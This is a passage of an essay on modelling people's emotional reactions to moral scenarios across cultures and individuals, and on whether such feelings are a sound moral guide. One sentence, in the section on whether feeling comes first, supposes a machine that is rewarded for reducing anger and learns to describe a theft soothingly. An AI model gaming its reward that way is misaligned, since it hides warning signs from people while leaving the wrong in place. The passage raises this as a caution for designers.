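Haidt and colleagues also tested whether feelings or perceived harm better predicted judgement. For each participant, they counted the stories in which her answers agreed, for example because the act both bothered her and was wrong everywhere, or neither. Four of the twelve groups were mostly permissive: the three groups of students and the private-school children in Philadelphia. In these groups, perceived harm agreed with the judgement 66% of the time and being bothered 55%. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, being bothered did better, at 70% against 56%. (The remaining group, private-school children in Porto Alegre, was evenly divided.)

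The researchers suggest that the groups differed in what they accepted as a reason to condemn an act. Some accepted "Because that's disgusting," while others required that someone be harmed. People who condemned an act sometimes struggled to explain why, such as one child who hesitantly suggested that the flag might clog the drain.

Each group had only 30 people, and the researchers had to recruit the groups in different ways. In Philadelphia all the poorer participants were Black and all the richer ones White, so the study can't separate class from race there, although the class gap also appeared in Porto Alegre, where all the participants were White. The study asked whether people were bothered, which doesn't distinguish disgust from anger, so it doesn't test whether culture shapes the emotions themselves. It is better evidence that the link between feeling and judgement varies. A learned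 affect model could correctly predict that Philadelphia students would be bothered and still predict poorly what they thought was wrong.

### When a culture is too large a unit

People of the same city and class can still disagree about a moral scenario. Among poorer adults in Porto Alegre, 53% thought it was wrong everywhere for the brother and sister to kiss, so a model that gave one answer for the whole group would be wrong about at least 47% of them.

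People who favour individual models can point to ratings of offensive text. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three collections in which many people had rated the same items. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about an item, and two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups. However, these are yes-or-no ratings of offence, and some of the unexplained disagreement is probably noise, because people don't always give the same rating twice.

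Small effects on individuals can still make a clear difference between groups. Suppose two groups' average ratings are three points apart, and ratings within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. A random member of the lower group will outscore a random member of the higher group about 24% of the time, but the averages of 100 people from each group will almost never be in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues explain that the error of an average (σ²/n) shrinks with more raters, while the difference between groups remains. Group information is therefore more useful for predicting whether a poster would offend people in Recife generally than whether it would offend one particular resident.

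### How to build a conditional model

The simplest method is to fit a separate model for each group. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits 24 moral weights for each of 137 countries, using answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save. It leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios because each country's model is fitted only to that country's answers.

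A builder can instead train one model for everyone and give it facts about the person along with the scenario. Wang and colleagues gave language models a rater's demographic profile and had them estimate how the general public would rate a text. The models then predicted whether the rater's group would raise, lower or not change her rating relative to that estimate, and gave a final answer. In the reaction equation, the public's rating is roughly μ + S and the adjustment is G + GS.

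Other designs learn about each rater from her ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several of them, including matrix factorisation, which finds a short list of numbers u_i for each person and v_j for each item. In its simplest form, the predicted rating is

R_ij = u_i · v_j

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If the numbers happened to capture sensitivity to disrespect and to cruelty, someone with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 would react to a flag story with values of 5 and 0 at a strength of 4.5. The method can't handle a new scenario, because it has no v_j for it. Jury Learning, another design in the comparison, avoids this by reading the text itself and combining it with learned numbers for the rater and for the groups she belongs to. A builder can also share most of a network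 among all raters and give each one her own final layer, as *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes.

A model can describe a person's values in words, which people can check more easily than lists of numbers. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The descriptions usually helped more than demographic information did, though less than the original ratings.

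A model can also predict the distribution of reactions instead of a single number. If half of a town rates its distress about an abortion at 1 and the other half at 9, the average is 5, a rating nobody gave. A predicted distribution can show both peaks. Sorensen and colleagues note that this approach needs many people to rate the same items and doesn't reveal which people disagree or why.

Leaving out disagreement can affect even how a model ranks options. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on humanitarian aid, explains that when developers train a model on pairwise choices without information about what makes people choose differently, its scores amount to a Borda count. In a Borda count, an option earns a point from each voter for every alternative that the voter ranks below it. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B to C, and 40% prefer B to C to A. B earns 1.4 points per person and A earns 1.2,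 so the model ranks B first even though 60% of people would choose A over B. The scores also don't show that people were split into two groups.

### Partial pooling

Separate models ignore what groups have in common, while a pooled model ignores how they differ. Partial pooling estimates a group's reaction by combining the group's own average with the overall average:

estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average

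w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

As before, τ² is the variance between groups, σ² is the variance among people within a group, and n is the number of raters from the group. The weight w on the group's own data rises towards 1 as n grows.

Suppose people rate their reaction to a family eating its dog from −10 (very upset) to +10 (very pleased). The overall mean is −4, but raters from one group average −1. Let the variance between group means, τ², be 2.25 and the variance of ratings within a group, σ², be 9. With 5 raters from the group, σ²/n is 1.8, so the weight on the group's own average, w, is 2.25/(2.25 + 1.8), or 0.56. The estimate for the group is −2.33, a little over halfway from the overall mean to the group's average. With 50 raters, w is 0.93 and the estimate is −1.22.

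The formula also gives the error to expect on average over many such groups, provided the builder knows the two variances:

| Raters from the group | Weight on own data | Estimate | Squared error, own average only | Squared error, overall average only | Squared error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | −2.33 | 1.80 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.93 | −1.22 | 0.18 | 2.25 | 0.17 |

Partial pooling makes a big difference with 5 raters and hardly any with 50. However, it makes the estimates for some groups worse. If this group's true average is −1, partial pooling with 5 raters has an expected squared error of 2.33, compared with 1.80 for the group's own average. If the groups' true averages follow a bell curve, about one in ten groups would be far enough from the overall mean for partial pooling to increase the expected error. These groups have the most distinctive reactions,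 so they most need a conditional model.

The builder can reduce the problem by pooling each group with similar groups instead of with the whole world, but then has to decide which groups are similar. The same method works for individuals. The model pulls the estimate for a person towards her group's average until she has given enough answers of her own.

### Eight answers about a self-driving car

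Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used partial pooling to infer a person's moral weights from a few answers to the Moral Machine. Each session has 13 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must either stay on course or swerve, and the choice determines which characters die. The twenty kinds of character include old men, doctors, criminals and dogs.

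The model describes each outcome by who survives and by facts such as whether they were crossing on a red light. It converts this description into 18 more abstract features, such as "old" or "female". Each person has a weight for every feature, and an outcome's utility is the sum of its features multiplied by her weights. If U is the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying, then

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

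Suppose swerving saves one child and staying saves two adults. Someone who gives a child a weight of 0.8 and an adult 0.3 has U = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model gives her a 55% chance of swerving. For someone who gives the child a weight of 1.5 instead, U is 0.9 and the chance is 71%.

Eight yes-or-no answers can't determine 18 weights on their own, so the model assumes that each person's weights come from a distribution for her group:

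w_i ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

Here w^g is the average of the group's weights, which Kim and colleagues treat as its norm. The matrix Σ^g describes how much members' weights differ on each feature and which weights are correlated. If people who care a lot about infants usually also care about pregnant women, a person's answer about infants changes the model's estimates of both weights. The model estimates the individual weights, the group's norm and Σ^g together, using Bayes' rule.

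To test this, the team drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents, trained the hierarchical model on each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. They compared it with two models that used the same weights for everyone and a third that was fitted to each person separately. Because of that separate fitting, the third model's accuracy didn't improve as the sample grew, while the hierarchical model's did. The researchers attribute the hierarchical model's higher accuracy to its individual weights and group structure.

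But the test treated each random sample as one group, regardless of its members' countries. So it supports giving people their own weights around a common centre, but doesn't show whether that centre should differ by culture. The model also predicts moral judgements, not emotional reactions, and it assumes that weights are stable and can simply be added together. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of decisions about who should get a kidney, questions whether either assumption suits moral preferences.

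Later models still learn from a few answers but rely less on features chosen by hand. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model suggest reasons for each option in everyday moral dilemmas and condense those reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy and respect for tradition. They then estimated each participant's ten weights from 20 choices. The resulting predictions were 8.1 percentage points more accurate than those of a similar model built on ten random dimensions. In another group, letting people confirm or delete the model's guesses about them raised accuracy by 4.5 points.

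These are large gains, but both models in each comparison were personal ones, so the experiment doesn't show that personal weights beat shared ones. The method also doesn't use partial pooling across people. Without feedback, it pulls uncertain weights towards zero instead of towards a group's norm. It uses the same ten dimensions for everyone, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these may reflect the language model's biases. Someone whose main concern isn't among them will get a poor model however many choices she makes.

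*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies the same method to 2,387 raters from a five-country dataset. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) uses no explicit weights. It shows a language model 20 of a person's decisions about kidney patients, then has it predict the next 20.

### What conditioning costs

The most common complaint about conditional models is that they stereotype people. Given only that someone is a poorer adult from Recife, a model would predict that she considers the siblings' kissing wrong everywhere, and that prediction would be incorrect for one person in three. Sorensen and colleagues warn that grouping people can hide the differences among them. A pooled model also stereotypes, because it treats everyone as a typical member of its training group. It seems better to use the group for a first guess and let a person's own answers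 override it, as Kim's model does. People may do something similar with each other. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), volunteers predicted the choices of artificial agents, and a model of gradual updating explained their predictions better than one that sorted the agents into types.

Dividing people more finely also leaves fewer of them in each group. Fifty countries, two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education make 1,200 groups, and ten raters in each would mean 12,000 ratings for every scenario. Partial pooling makes small groups usable but, as already described, pulls estimates for unusual groups toward the average. Personal models start with no data, and someone has to put up with their early mistakes. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a household robot that steals candy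 before it learns that its owner disapproves. In their simulations, systems whose judgments of similarity between actions were closer to people's took fewer harmful actions while learning.

Privacy is a more serious problem for personal models than for group ones. A list of someone's moral weights could reveal her religion or politics, even if she only answered questions about cars and kidneys. Partly for this reason, Sorensen and colleagues suggest sorting people into a few clusters and giving each a shared description. Letting people read and edit their own profiles gives them some control but doesn't guarantee that the profiles are right. When Wojtowicz and colleagues repeated their experiment with films, participants preferred the summaries that included their confirmations and deletions, but these didn't make the predictions more accurate.

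Someone also has to decide who belongs to which group. A university student in Recife is Brazilian, but his responses to these stories are closer to those of a student in Philadelphia than to those of a night-school pupil across town. Sorensen and colleagues propose assigning each person to the cluster whose description best predicts her ratings, which avoids having to choose between nationality and class. This works only after she has rated something, and the model's builder still has to choose the number of clusters.

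Membership in a cultural group can also change over time. Mesquita and her co-workers studied Korean immigrants in the United States and Turkish immigrants in Belgium, and found that people's emotional patterns were closer to the majority's if they had spent more of their lives in the new country. A woman who moved from Seoul to Chicago at twelve might belong partly to both groups, in proportions that shift as she gets older. A model could allow for that, but someone would have to set the proportions until she had answered enough questions that they no longer mattered.

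## The case against taking emotional reactions as a moral guide

Both sides of the debate over one model or many assume that accurate predictions of people's feelings would be a good guide to human values. Some philosophers reject this assumption. In their view, a learned affect model predicts the wrong thing, and fitting it to more cultures or individuals doesn't help.

### Debunking a gut reaction

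In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that a man loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins and his cousins more than strangers, and that people's sense of duty follows the same order. Hume could not explain this pattern, but in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) the philosopher Peter Singer attributes it to natural selection, since genes that made animals favour close relatives were more likely to spread. If he is right, people would feel less duty to a stranger's child whether or not that child really matters less.

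He reasons the same way about the trolley cases, in a passage that Hauskeller (2015) quotes. For a long time people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stick or stone. They evolved quick emotional responses to that kind of violence, but not to killing from a distance by throwing a switch, because nobody could do that then.

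The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. People feel worse about the push than about the switch, and this feeling leads them to reject the push.
2. The extra feeling is a response to how the killer brings about the death.
3. That difference doesn't matter morally, since one person dies and five live either way.
4. So the extra feeling is poor evidence that pushing is worse.

This doesn't show that pushing is right. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare such arguments to the case of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she once swallowed a pill that made her believe it. The trees may still be native there (one species is), but she has lost her reason for thinking so.

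Accounts of the argument often give physical contact as the irrelevant feature. In *Pushing moral buttons* (2009), Joshua Greene and colleagues tested whether contact matters, using four versions of the footbridge case. The bystander pushes the man with his hands, pushes him with a pole, drops him through a trapdoor using a nearby switch, or does so using a distant switch. Comparing hands with pole isolates contact, and comparing the two switches isolates distance. Comparing the pole with the nearby switch isolates what the researchers call personal force, which is force that the killer's own muscles deliver to the victim. Personal force affected people's judgements when the killer used the victim's death as a means of saving the others, but not when the death was a side effect.

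Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, thinks few people would defend this sensitivity to how the harm is done if they reflected on it. If a friend called from the tracks for moral advice, you probably wouldn't say that it depends on whether he'd have to push the man or could use a switch. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), Greene argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act's rightness depends on its outcomes.

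The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes some philosophers' objection that no moral "ought" can follow from a psychological "is". Greene agrees. In his argument, psychology supplies the second step, and the third is a moral claim that he expects readers to accept already. But then the argument depends mostly on the third step, which rests on another intuition, though a calmer one. The third step is also less obvious than it looks, because personal force affected people's judgments only when the killer used someone's death as a means. Many philosophers since Aquinas have thought that using a person in this way is worse than causing his death as a foreseen side effect. Greene suspects that this distinction also reflects the limits of human minds, but he needs a separate argument for that.

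The argument may also discredit too much, because concern for suffering evolved as well. Natural selection might undermine the reason for saving the five along with the reason for sparing the one. Dale and Saad distinguish local debunking arguments, which target particular values such as retribution or favouritism towards one's own species, from global ones, which target all values. A global argument would leave a model builder without a target, because choosing a replacement for the emotional reactions would require a value judgement that the argument has already discredited. Under a local argument, the builder could keep most of the reactions and discount the part that comes from personal force, but she would need some basis other than the reactions for deciding what to discount.

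More data wouldn't provide that list. In the reaction equation, an evolved bias that everyone shares is part of the shared scenario effect S, which a pooled model learns best. Averaging over more people removes noise and individual peculiarities but not the shared bias. *Should we trust our moral intuitions*, a column in the magazine Respekt, makes the general point that intuitions can be universal and part of human nature without being right. Evidence that people everywhere feel alike therefore supports the claim that one model could predict their feelings, but it gives people little reason to follow that model.

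### The sentimentalist reply

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on feeling, so on their view a debunker can't reject feelings without also rejecting morality. Hume wrote that "Our sense of duty always follows the common and natural course of our passions." The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further and holds that to think an act wrong is to be disposed to feel certain emotions about it, such as guilt at doing it oneself and anger when someone else does. On his account, a person without these dispositions could recite moral rules but wouldn't think anything was wrong.

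The philosopher Shaun Nichols has a more moderate version, which Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman call "norms with feelings" in *When sentimental rules collide* (2011). On this account, a moral rule needs both a prohibition that people learn from others and a strong negative feeling about the act itself. Children learn not to call a teacher by her first name, but the thought of someone doing it upsets nobody, so the rule is only a convention. Hitting upsets people because they sympathize with the victim, and they think it is wrong even where the rules allow it. In one of Nichols's studies, people who were easily disgusted were more likely to think it was wrong for a dinner guest to spit into a napkin even if the rules allowed it.

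If this is right, the debunker is relying on feeling too. Someone who doesn't care about the five workmen has no reason to prefer one death to five. The debunker can weigh her concern for the five against her horror at the push, but both are feelings. This seems a fairly effective reply to the consequentialist, but it doesn't answer the objections to a learned affect model.

Morality may need some feelings, but that doesn't make every feeling right. Hume himself thought people should correct their feelings by taking a more general point of view than their own.

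Royzman and colleagues also found a problem with the theory, using dilemmas in which one strong feeling opposes another. In one, a woman hiking with her twin brother has a fit that will almost certainly leave her paralysed unless she has sex at once, and he is the only other person there. Disgust backs the rule against incest, and sympathy backs the duty to help her. If feelings give rules their moral force, easily disgusted people should tend to favour refusing, and very sympathetic people should tend to favour helping. Across three studies, the best predictor of people's answers was how they weighed the downsides of each option, not the strength of either feeling. Nichols's account doesn't directly address dilemmas, so he could still say that feelings explain why people treat both rules as moral.

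### Reactions as evidence

A middle position is that an emotional reaction is evidence, which people should weigh with everything else they know. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites James Woodward and John Allman for the idea that emotional intuitions are harmless shortcuts. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* gives intuitions a modest role and holds that there is no need to follow Singer in abandoning reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

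Greene is closer to this view than his critics sometimes suggest. He favours a theory that a type of action comes to feel bad because it has led to harm in the past, and still feels bad when people know it will do no harm this time. For instance, people dislike firing a fake gun at someone. A reaction learned this way will usually be sensible but occasionally badly wrong.

Bayes' rule shows what weighing a reaction would involve:

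odds that the act is wrong, after the reaction = odds before × P(recoil | wrong) / P(recoil | not wrong)

Suppose an act is equally likely to be wrong or permissible, and people recoil from 80% of wrong acts and 20% of permissible ones. If someone recoils from the act, the odds that it is wrong are multiplied by 4, and the probability rises from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that, among acts involving a push, people recoil from 90% of the wrong ones and 75% of the permissible ones. Recoil then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the probability rises to about 55%. If a thousand people all recoil because of the same inherited alarm, their agreement adds little evidence beyond one person's reaction.

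These percentages are hard to establish because nobody has an agreed list of wrong acts to check moral feelings against, the way an engineer can check a smoke alarm against actual fires. Singer and Prinz would give very different estimates.

### How closely feelings match verdicts

For a model builder, it also matters how strongly people's feelings are related to their own verdicts. In *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* (2016), Horne and Powell had participants rate their current emotions, then look for Waldo in three pictures as a distraction. Participants next read one dilemma and rated their emotions again. Horne and Powell treated the change between the two ratings as the emotional reaction. Participants then judged the act in the dilemma on a six-point scale from completely inappropriate to completely appropriate.

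The first experiment used 44 dilemmas from Greene's early brain-imaging work. Personal dilemmas, in which the harm is intimate and direct, raised hostility more than impersonal ones did. The hostility scale includes words such as "angry", "disgusted" and "scornful". But the personal dilemmas were also gorier. Some involved cutting off a man's head or smothering a baby, while an impersonal one might be about voting for an environmental policy that would harm people.

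Horne and Powell therefore adapted eight matched pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, an astronaut's position in a doorway will stop a space station's fire system from working, and the participant considers pushing him back into the module or pressing a switch that seals the door before he reaches it. He dies either way. Among 616 participants, the personal versions still produced stronger negative feelings, but only slightly. The gap in appropriateness ratings didn't shrink. Personal acts averaged 2.98 and impersonal acts 3.75, compared with 2.82 and 3.47 in the first experiment.

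Approval had a correlation of −0.11 with hostility, 0.12 with positive feelings, −0.03 with negative feelings in general, and practically zero with guilt. Its correlation with gender was −0.18, so gender predicted participants' verdicts better than any of the emotions measured. Horne and Powell also estimated that personal harm had an indirect effect on verdicts of −0.03 points through hostility and a remaining direct effect of −0.72, so about 4% of the total effect ran through hostility.

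These results cast some doubt on the first step of the debunking argument, the claim that feelings produce the verdict. A debunker could drop that claim and argue only that personal force affects the verdict, whatever the mechanism. That might still discredit the verdict, but the argument would no longer be about feelings in particular.

The experiment relied on self-reports, which miss unconscious emotion, and asking people about their feelings may change how much they rely on them. Participants also reported how they felt while reading, not how they expected to feel after pushing someone, and Horne and Powell think anticipated feelings might influence verdicts more.

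Emotions correlate more strongly with moral judgments when the acts are more varied. Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015), in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, wrote 40 scenarios, about half of them good acts and half bad, and had ten people rate each one. The more anger or disgust people felt, the worse they rated the act (correlations of −0.53 for anger and −0.46 for disgust). Anger and disgust often occur together, so the researchers also calculated each correlation with the other emotion held constant. This reduced the correlation to −0.36 for anger and −0.22 for disgust. Anger alone accounted for 29% of the variation in moral ratings, and adding disgust raised this only to 32%.

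Some of the remaining disgust may be a response to blood, saliva and sex. In a second study, 90 students read 22 scenarios, some immoral and some not, with or without such possible sources of infection. Disgust averaged 1.9 out of 7 for scenarios with a possible source of infection and 0.2 for those without. Its correlation with immorality across all scenarios was 0.08. However, students could choose only one emotion per scenario, so someone who felt both angry and disgusted at a theft might have scored zero for disgust.

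The gap between 0.53 and 0.11 comes partly from the researchers' choice of scenarios. Almost any measure of feeling will distinguish kind acts from cruel ones. Horne and Powell's dilemmas are harder to tell apart by feeling because they all involve harming someone for a greater benefit. People would most want guidance in such cases.

### Does the feeling come first?

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that feelings cause verdicts. In *Emotion and moral judgment*, Avramova and Inbar (2013) distinguish the claim that emotions follow from moral judgements from two stronger claims: that emotions make wrong acts seem worse, and that they can turn a neutral act into a moral matter. They found plenty of evidence that emotions and judgements occur together, but all three claims predict that. They considered the evidence for the last claim very limited.

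A third factor could also produce both the anger and the verdict. If a person's appraisal of how unfair an act is correlates at 0.7 with both her anger and her verdict, and nothing else links the two, then anger and verdict will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 even though neither affects the other. That is close to the correlation Kayyal and colleagues found.

Experiments can give better evidence by causing a feeling unrelated to the act. Avramova and Inbar describe studies in which people judged wrongdoing more harshly after a bad smell, a disgusting film or a bitter drink, or while sitting in a dirty room. In 2015 the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such studies, including unpublished ones. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which is very small. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and when Landy and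 Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01. So a passing feeling of disgust probably has little or no general effect on moral judgement. These experiments didn't test disgust at the act itself, which might still have an effect.

Anger may work differently. In another experiment that Avramova and Inbar review, people watched a video of a man beating up a teenager and then judged unrelated cases of carelessness that hurt someone. Their anger at the attacker made them more punitive towards the careless people, but only if they believed he had escaped punishment. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions* also counts brain-injury studies as support for the view that emotion helps cause moral judgments.

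A builder who only wants to predict moral verdicts can mostly ignore whether emotions cause them, since emotions can be useful predictors either way. The question matters a great deal once the predicted emotion becomes a reward. A machine rewarded for causing less anger might learn to describe a theft in soothing words. If anger merely follows from seeing that an act is unfair, the machine would have removed a warning sign without making the theft any less unfair.

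### Feelings in the story

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), Saim and Jiang tested whether emotional wording changes a language model's verdicts. They took 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. GPT-5.1 added a positive or negative emotion to each ("Feeling joy, I am buying…"), and seven models rated the acceptability of every version from 1 to 7.

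| Who rated | Average change with a positive emotion | Average change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people (100 situations) | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang ran a second test on claims about what someone deserves, using sets of two reasonable and two unreasonable versions. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to buy dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. With a negative emotion added, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable versions above the reasonable ones, or otherwise reversed its original order, in 20% of sets. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash did so in 3% or 4%.

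Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts. That seems too strong for a comparison with four people, whose average changes for negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B also shifted in the same directions as the human average, and remorse made acts more acceptable to people and to most of the models. The researchers told the models to consider how much the added emotion changed acceptability, which may have made them more likely to report a change. The smallest models seem more easily swayed than these four people, but the study can't establish much more about how closely models resemble people.

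The study also doesn't test whether a judge's own feelings alter her verdict, because the emotion belongs to the person in the story. Remorse reveals something about the person who feels it, and it may be quite reasonable to judge him less harshly. The study is more useful as a warning that a learned affect model built on a small language model might react to the word "joy" even when the act is the same.

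### What a perfect model of feeling could predict

Suppose a builder solved every problem of culture and individuality, and her model predicted each person's feelings exactly. Its predictions of verdicts would still be limited by the link between the two. Take two people at random and guess that the one with the stronger feeling gives the harsher verdict (or, for positive feelings, the milder one). If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the chance of being right is

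1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the size of the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

| Feeling, predicted perfectly | Correlation with verdict | Variation in verdicts explained | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (Kayyal and colleagues) | 0.53 | 28% | 68% |
| Disgust (Kayyal and colleagues) | 0.46 | 21% | 65% |
| Positive feelings (Horne and Powell) | 0.12 | 1% | 54% |
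| Hostility (Horne and Powell) | 0.11 | 1% | 53% |
| Guilt (Horne and Powell) | 0.00 | 0% | 50% |

For the dilemmas, that is barely better than chance. A model that combined several emotions would do somewhat better, and so might one that predicted a group's average verdict. But a builder who wants verdicts can ask for them with one more question in the same survey. Singer would still not accept the resulting model as a moral guide, because it would only predict what people think is wrong.

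Using people's feelings in place of their moral judgments could also restrict them in ways they don't want. Going by the averages in Haidt and colleagues' study, the Philadelphia students wanted nobody to interfere in at least seven out of ten cases where an offensive act bothered them. A filter that blocked whatever upset these students would mostly block acts they thought nobody should stop.

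## How much people within one society differ

A model would need only one set of predictions for Chicago if nearly everyone there felt the same way about the footbridge case. Psychologists have found that answers to moral dilemmas vary within a society with empathy, personality, sex, age and politics, and that some brain injuries change people's answers a great deal. Most of these studies recorded verdicts on trolley-style dilemmas rather than feelings, so they are only indirect evidence about emotional reactions.

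### Empathy and callousness

Empathic concern is the warmth and compassion someone feels for a person in distress. In 2013 Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Liane Young found that people who accepted killing one person to save several had less of it than people who refused. Someone who would push a stranger off a bridge to save five workmen may care more about the workmen or less about the stranger, and a model can't determine which from her verdict alone.

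Psychopathic traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, seem to predict moral decisions less well than their reputation suggests. In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies of more than 4,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.16 between the two. With a correlation that size, a guess based only on these traits about which of two people will be more willing to sacrifice someone is right about 55% of the time. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser had earlier compared psychopathic offenders with other offenders and with healthy people, and found much the same pattern of verdicts in all three groups. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Their dilemmas were a better test of knowing than of caring, so the groups' feelings could have differed much more than their answers.

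People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. Indrajeet Patil and Giorgia Silani found in 2014 that people with more of this trait were more willing to accept personal harm for a greater good, and that lower empathic concern accounted for the link. In a later study of autistic adults, Patil and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. Autistic traits were associated with more distress in demanding social situations and therefore less willingness to sacrifice someone, while alexithymia, which is common among autistic people, was associated with greater willingness. Overall, the autistic and non-autistic groups gave similar verdicts, so a model given only each person's group would have missed how both traits were related to individual verdicts.

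### Damage behind the forehead

Much larger differences appear in people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues tested six such patients, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six patients were more willing than the others to approve of a personal harm that saved more lives, such as smothering a baby whose crying would give away a group of people in hiding. But they still objected, much as the others did, to harm that served only somebody's convenience, such as a teenager killing her unwanted newborn.

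Koenigs and colleagues did not measure what the patients felt as they read the dilemmas, but in 2010 Giovanna Moretto, Elisabetta Làdavas and colleagues recorded skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly. Healthy people showed this response before approving of a personal harm, and those with stronger responses approved of such harms less often. Patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response. This is some of the best evidence that a missing emotional reaction can accompany a different moral judgment, although the study included very few people.

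Even a large effect contributes little to the variation in a whole society if few people have the condition. Suppose a fraction p of people have it, and it shifts their reactions by d standard deviations. Compared with the variance among people who are alike in this respect, it adds

p(1 − p)d²

If one person in a thousand had this damage, and it shifted their answers by two standard deviations, it would add only 0.4% to the variance in answers. A pooled model could therefore predict every such patient's answers badly and still score very well on average.

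### Men and women, old and young

Sex has a smaller effect than brain damage but divides the population roughly in half. In 2015 Rebecca Friesdorf, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants. They compared dilemmas in which causing harm led to the best outcome with dilemmas in which it didn't, to separate aversion to harming people from concern for outcomes. Women were more averse to harm than men by 0.57 standard deviations, while men were more concerned with outcomes by only 0.10 standard deviations.

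With p at one half and d at 0.57, the formula gives 0.08, or about 7.5% of the total variance in aversion to harm. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen woman will be more averse to harm than a randomly chosen man about 66% of the time. This difference would be useful for predicting averages, but a model that relied on sex alone would rank about one in three such pairs incorrectly.

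Older people also tend to be less willing than younger people to sacrifice one person to save several, as Simon McNair and colleagues reported in 2019. One survey can't show whether people become more reluctant as they age or whether they grew up with different views. Ivar Hannikainen, Edouard Machery and Fiery Cushman found signs of a generational change. If that's right, a model trained on today's seventy-year-olds could be wrong about seventy-year-olds in 2060.

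### The same face, opposite effects

The same cue can also shift different people's judgments in opposite directions. Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues showed this in Singapore with 40 dilemmas like the footbridge case (*Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, 2014). Before each dilemma, a disgusted or neutral face appeared for about a sixtieth of a second, between scrambled images that kept participants from noticing it. Participants then rated on a four-point scale how acceptable it was to harm one person for the greater good.

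In two samples of 23 and 28 students, disgusted faces made people slightly more accepting on average (2.63 against 2.46), although the researchers had expected the opposite. The second sample had also filled in a questionnaire about how easily things disgust them. The more sensitive students generally became more accepting after disgusted faces, and the less sensitive ones became less accepting (the correlation between sensitivity and the change was 0.47).

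Another 26 students saw the faces for two or three seconds, long enough to notice them. This time the average was nearly the same after disgusted faces (2.41) as after neutral ones (2.40), but the correlation with sensitivity was still 0.43.

A simple invented rule shows how the average can stay still while the people move:

change in acceptability = 0.1 × (sensitivity − 5)

Someone with a sensitivity of 7 becomes 0.2 points more accepting, and someone with a sensitivity of 3 becomes 0.2 points less accepting. In a group whose average sensitivity is 5, the average change is zero. A model that learned only the average effect in this group would predict no change for anyone, while the same model trained on a more sensitive group would learn that disgust makes people more accepting.

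Ong and colleagues think this could explain why earlier experiments on disgust disagreed. It would also fit the near-zero average effect that Landy and Goodwin found across 50 studies, but the average would also be near zero if disgust affected no one. Because the correlation of 0.47 comes from only 28 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

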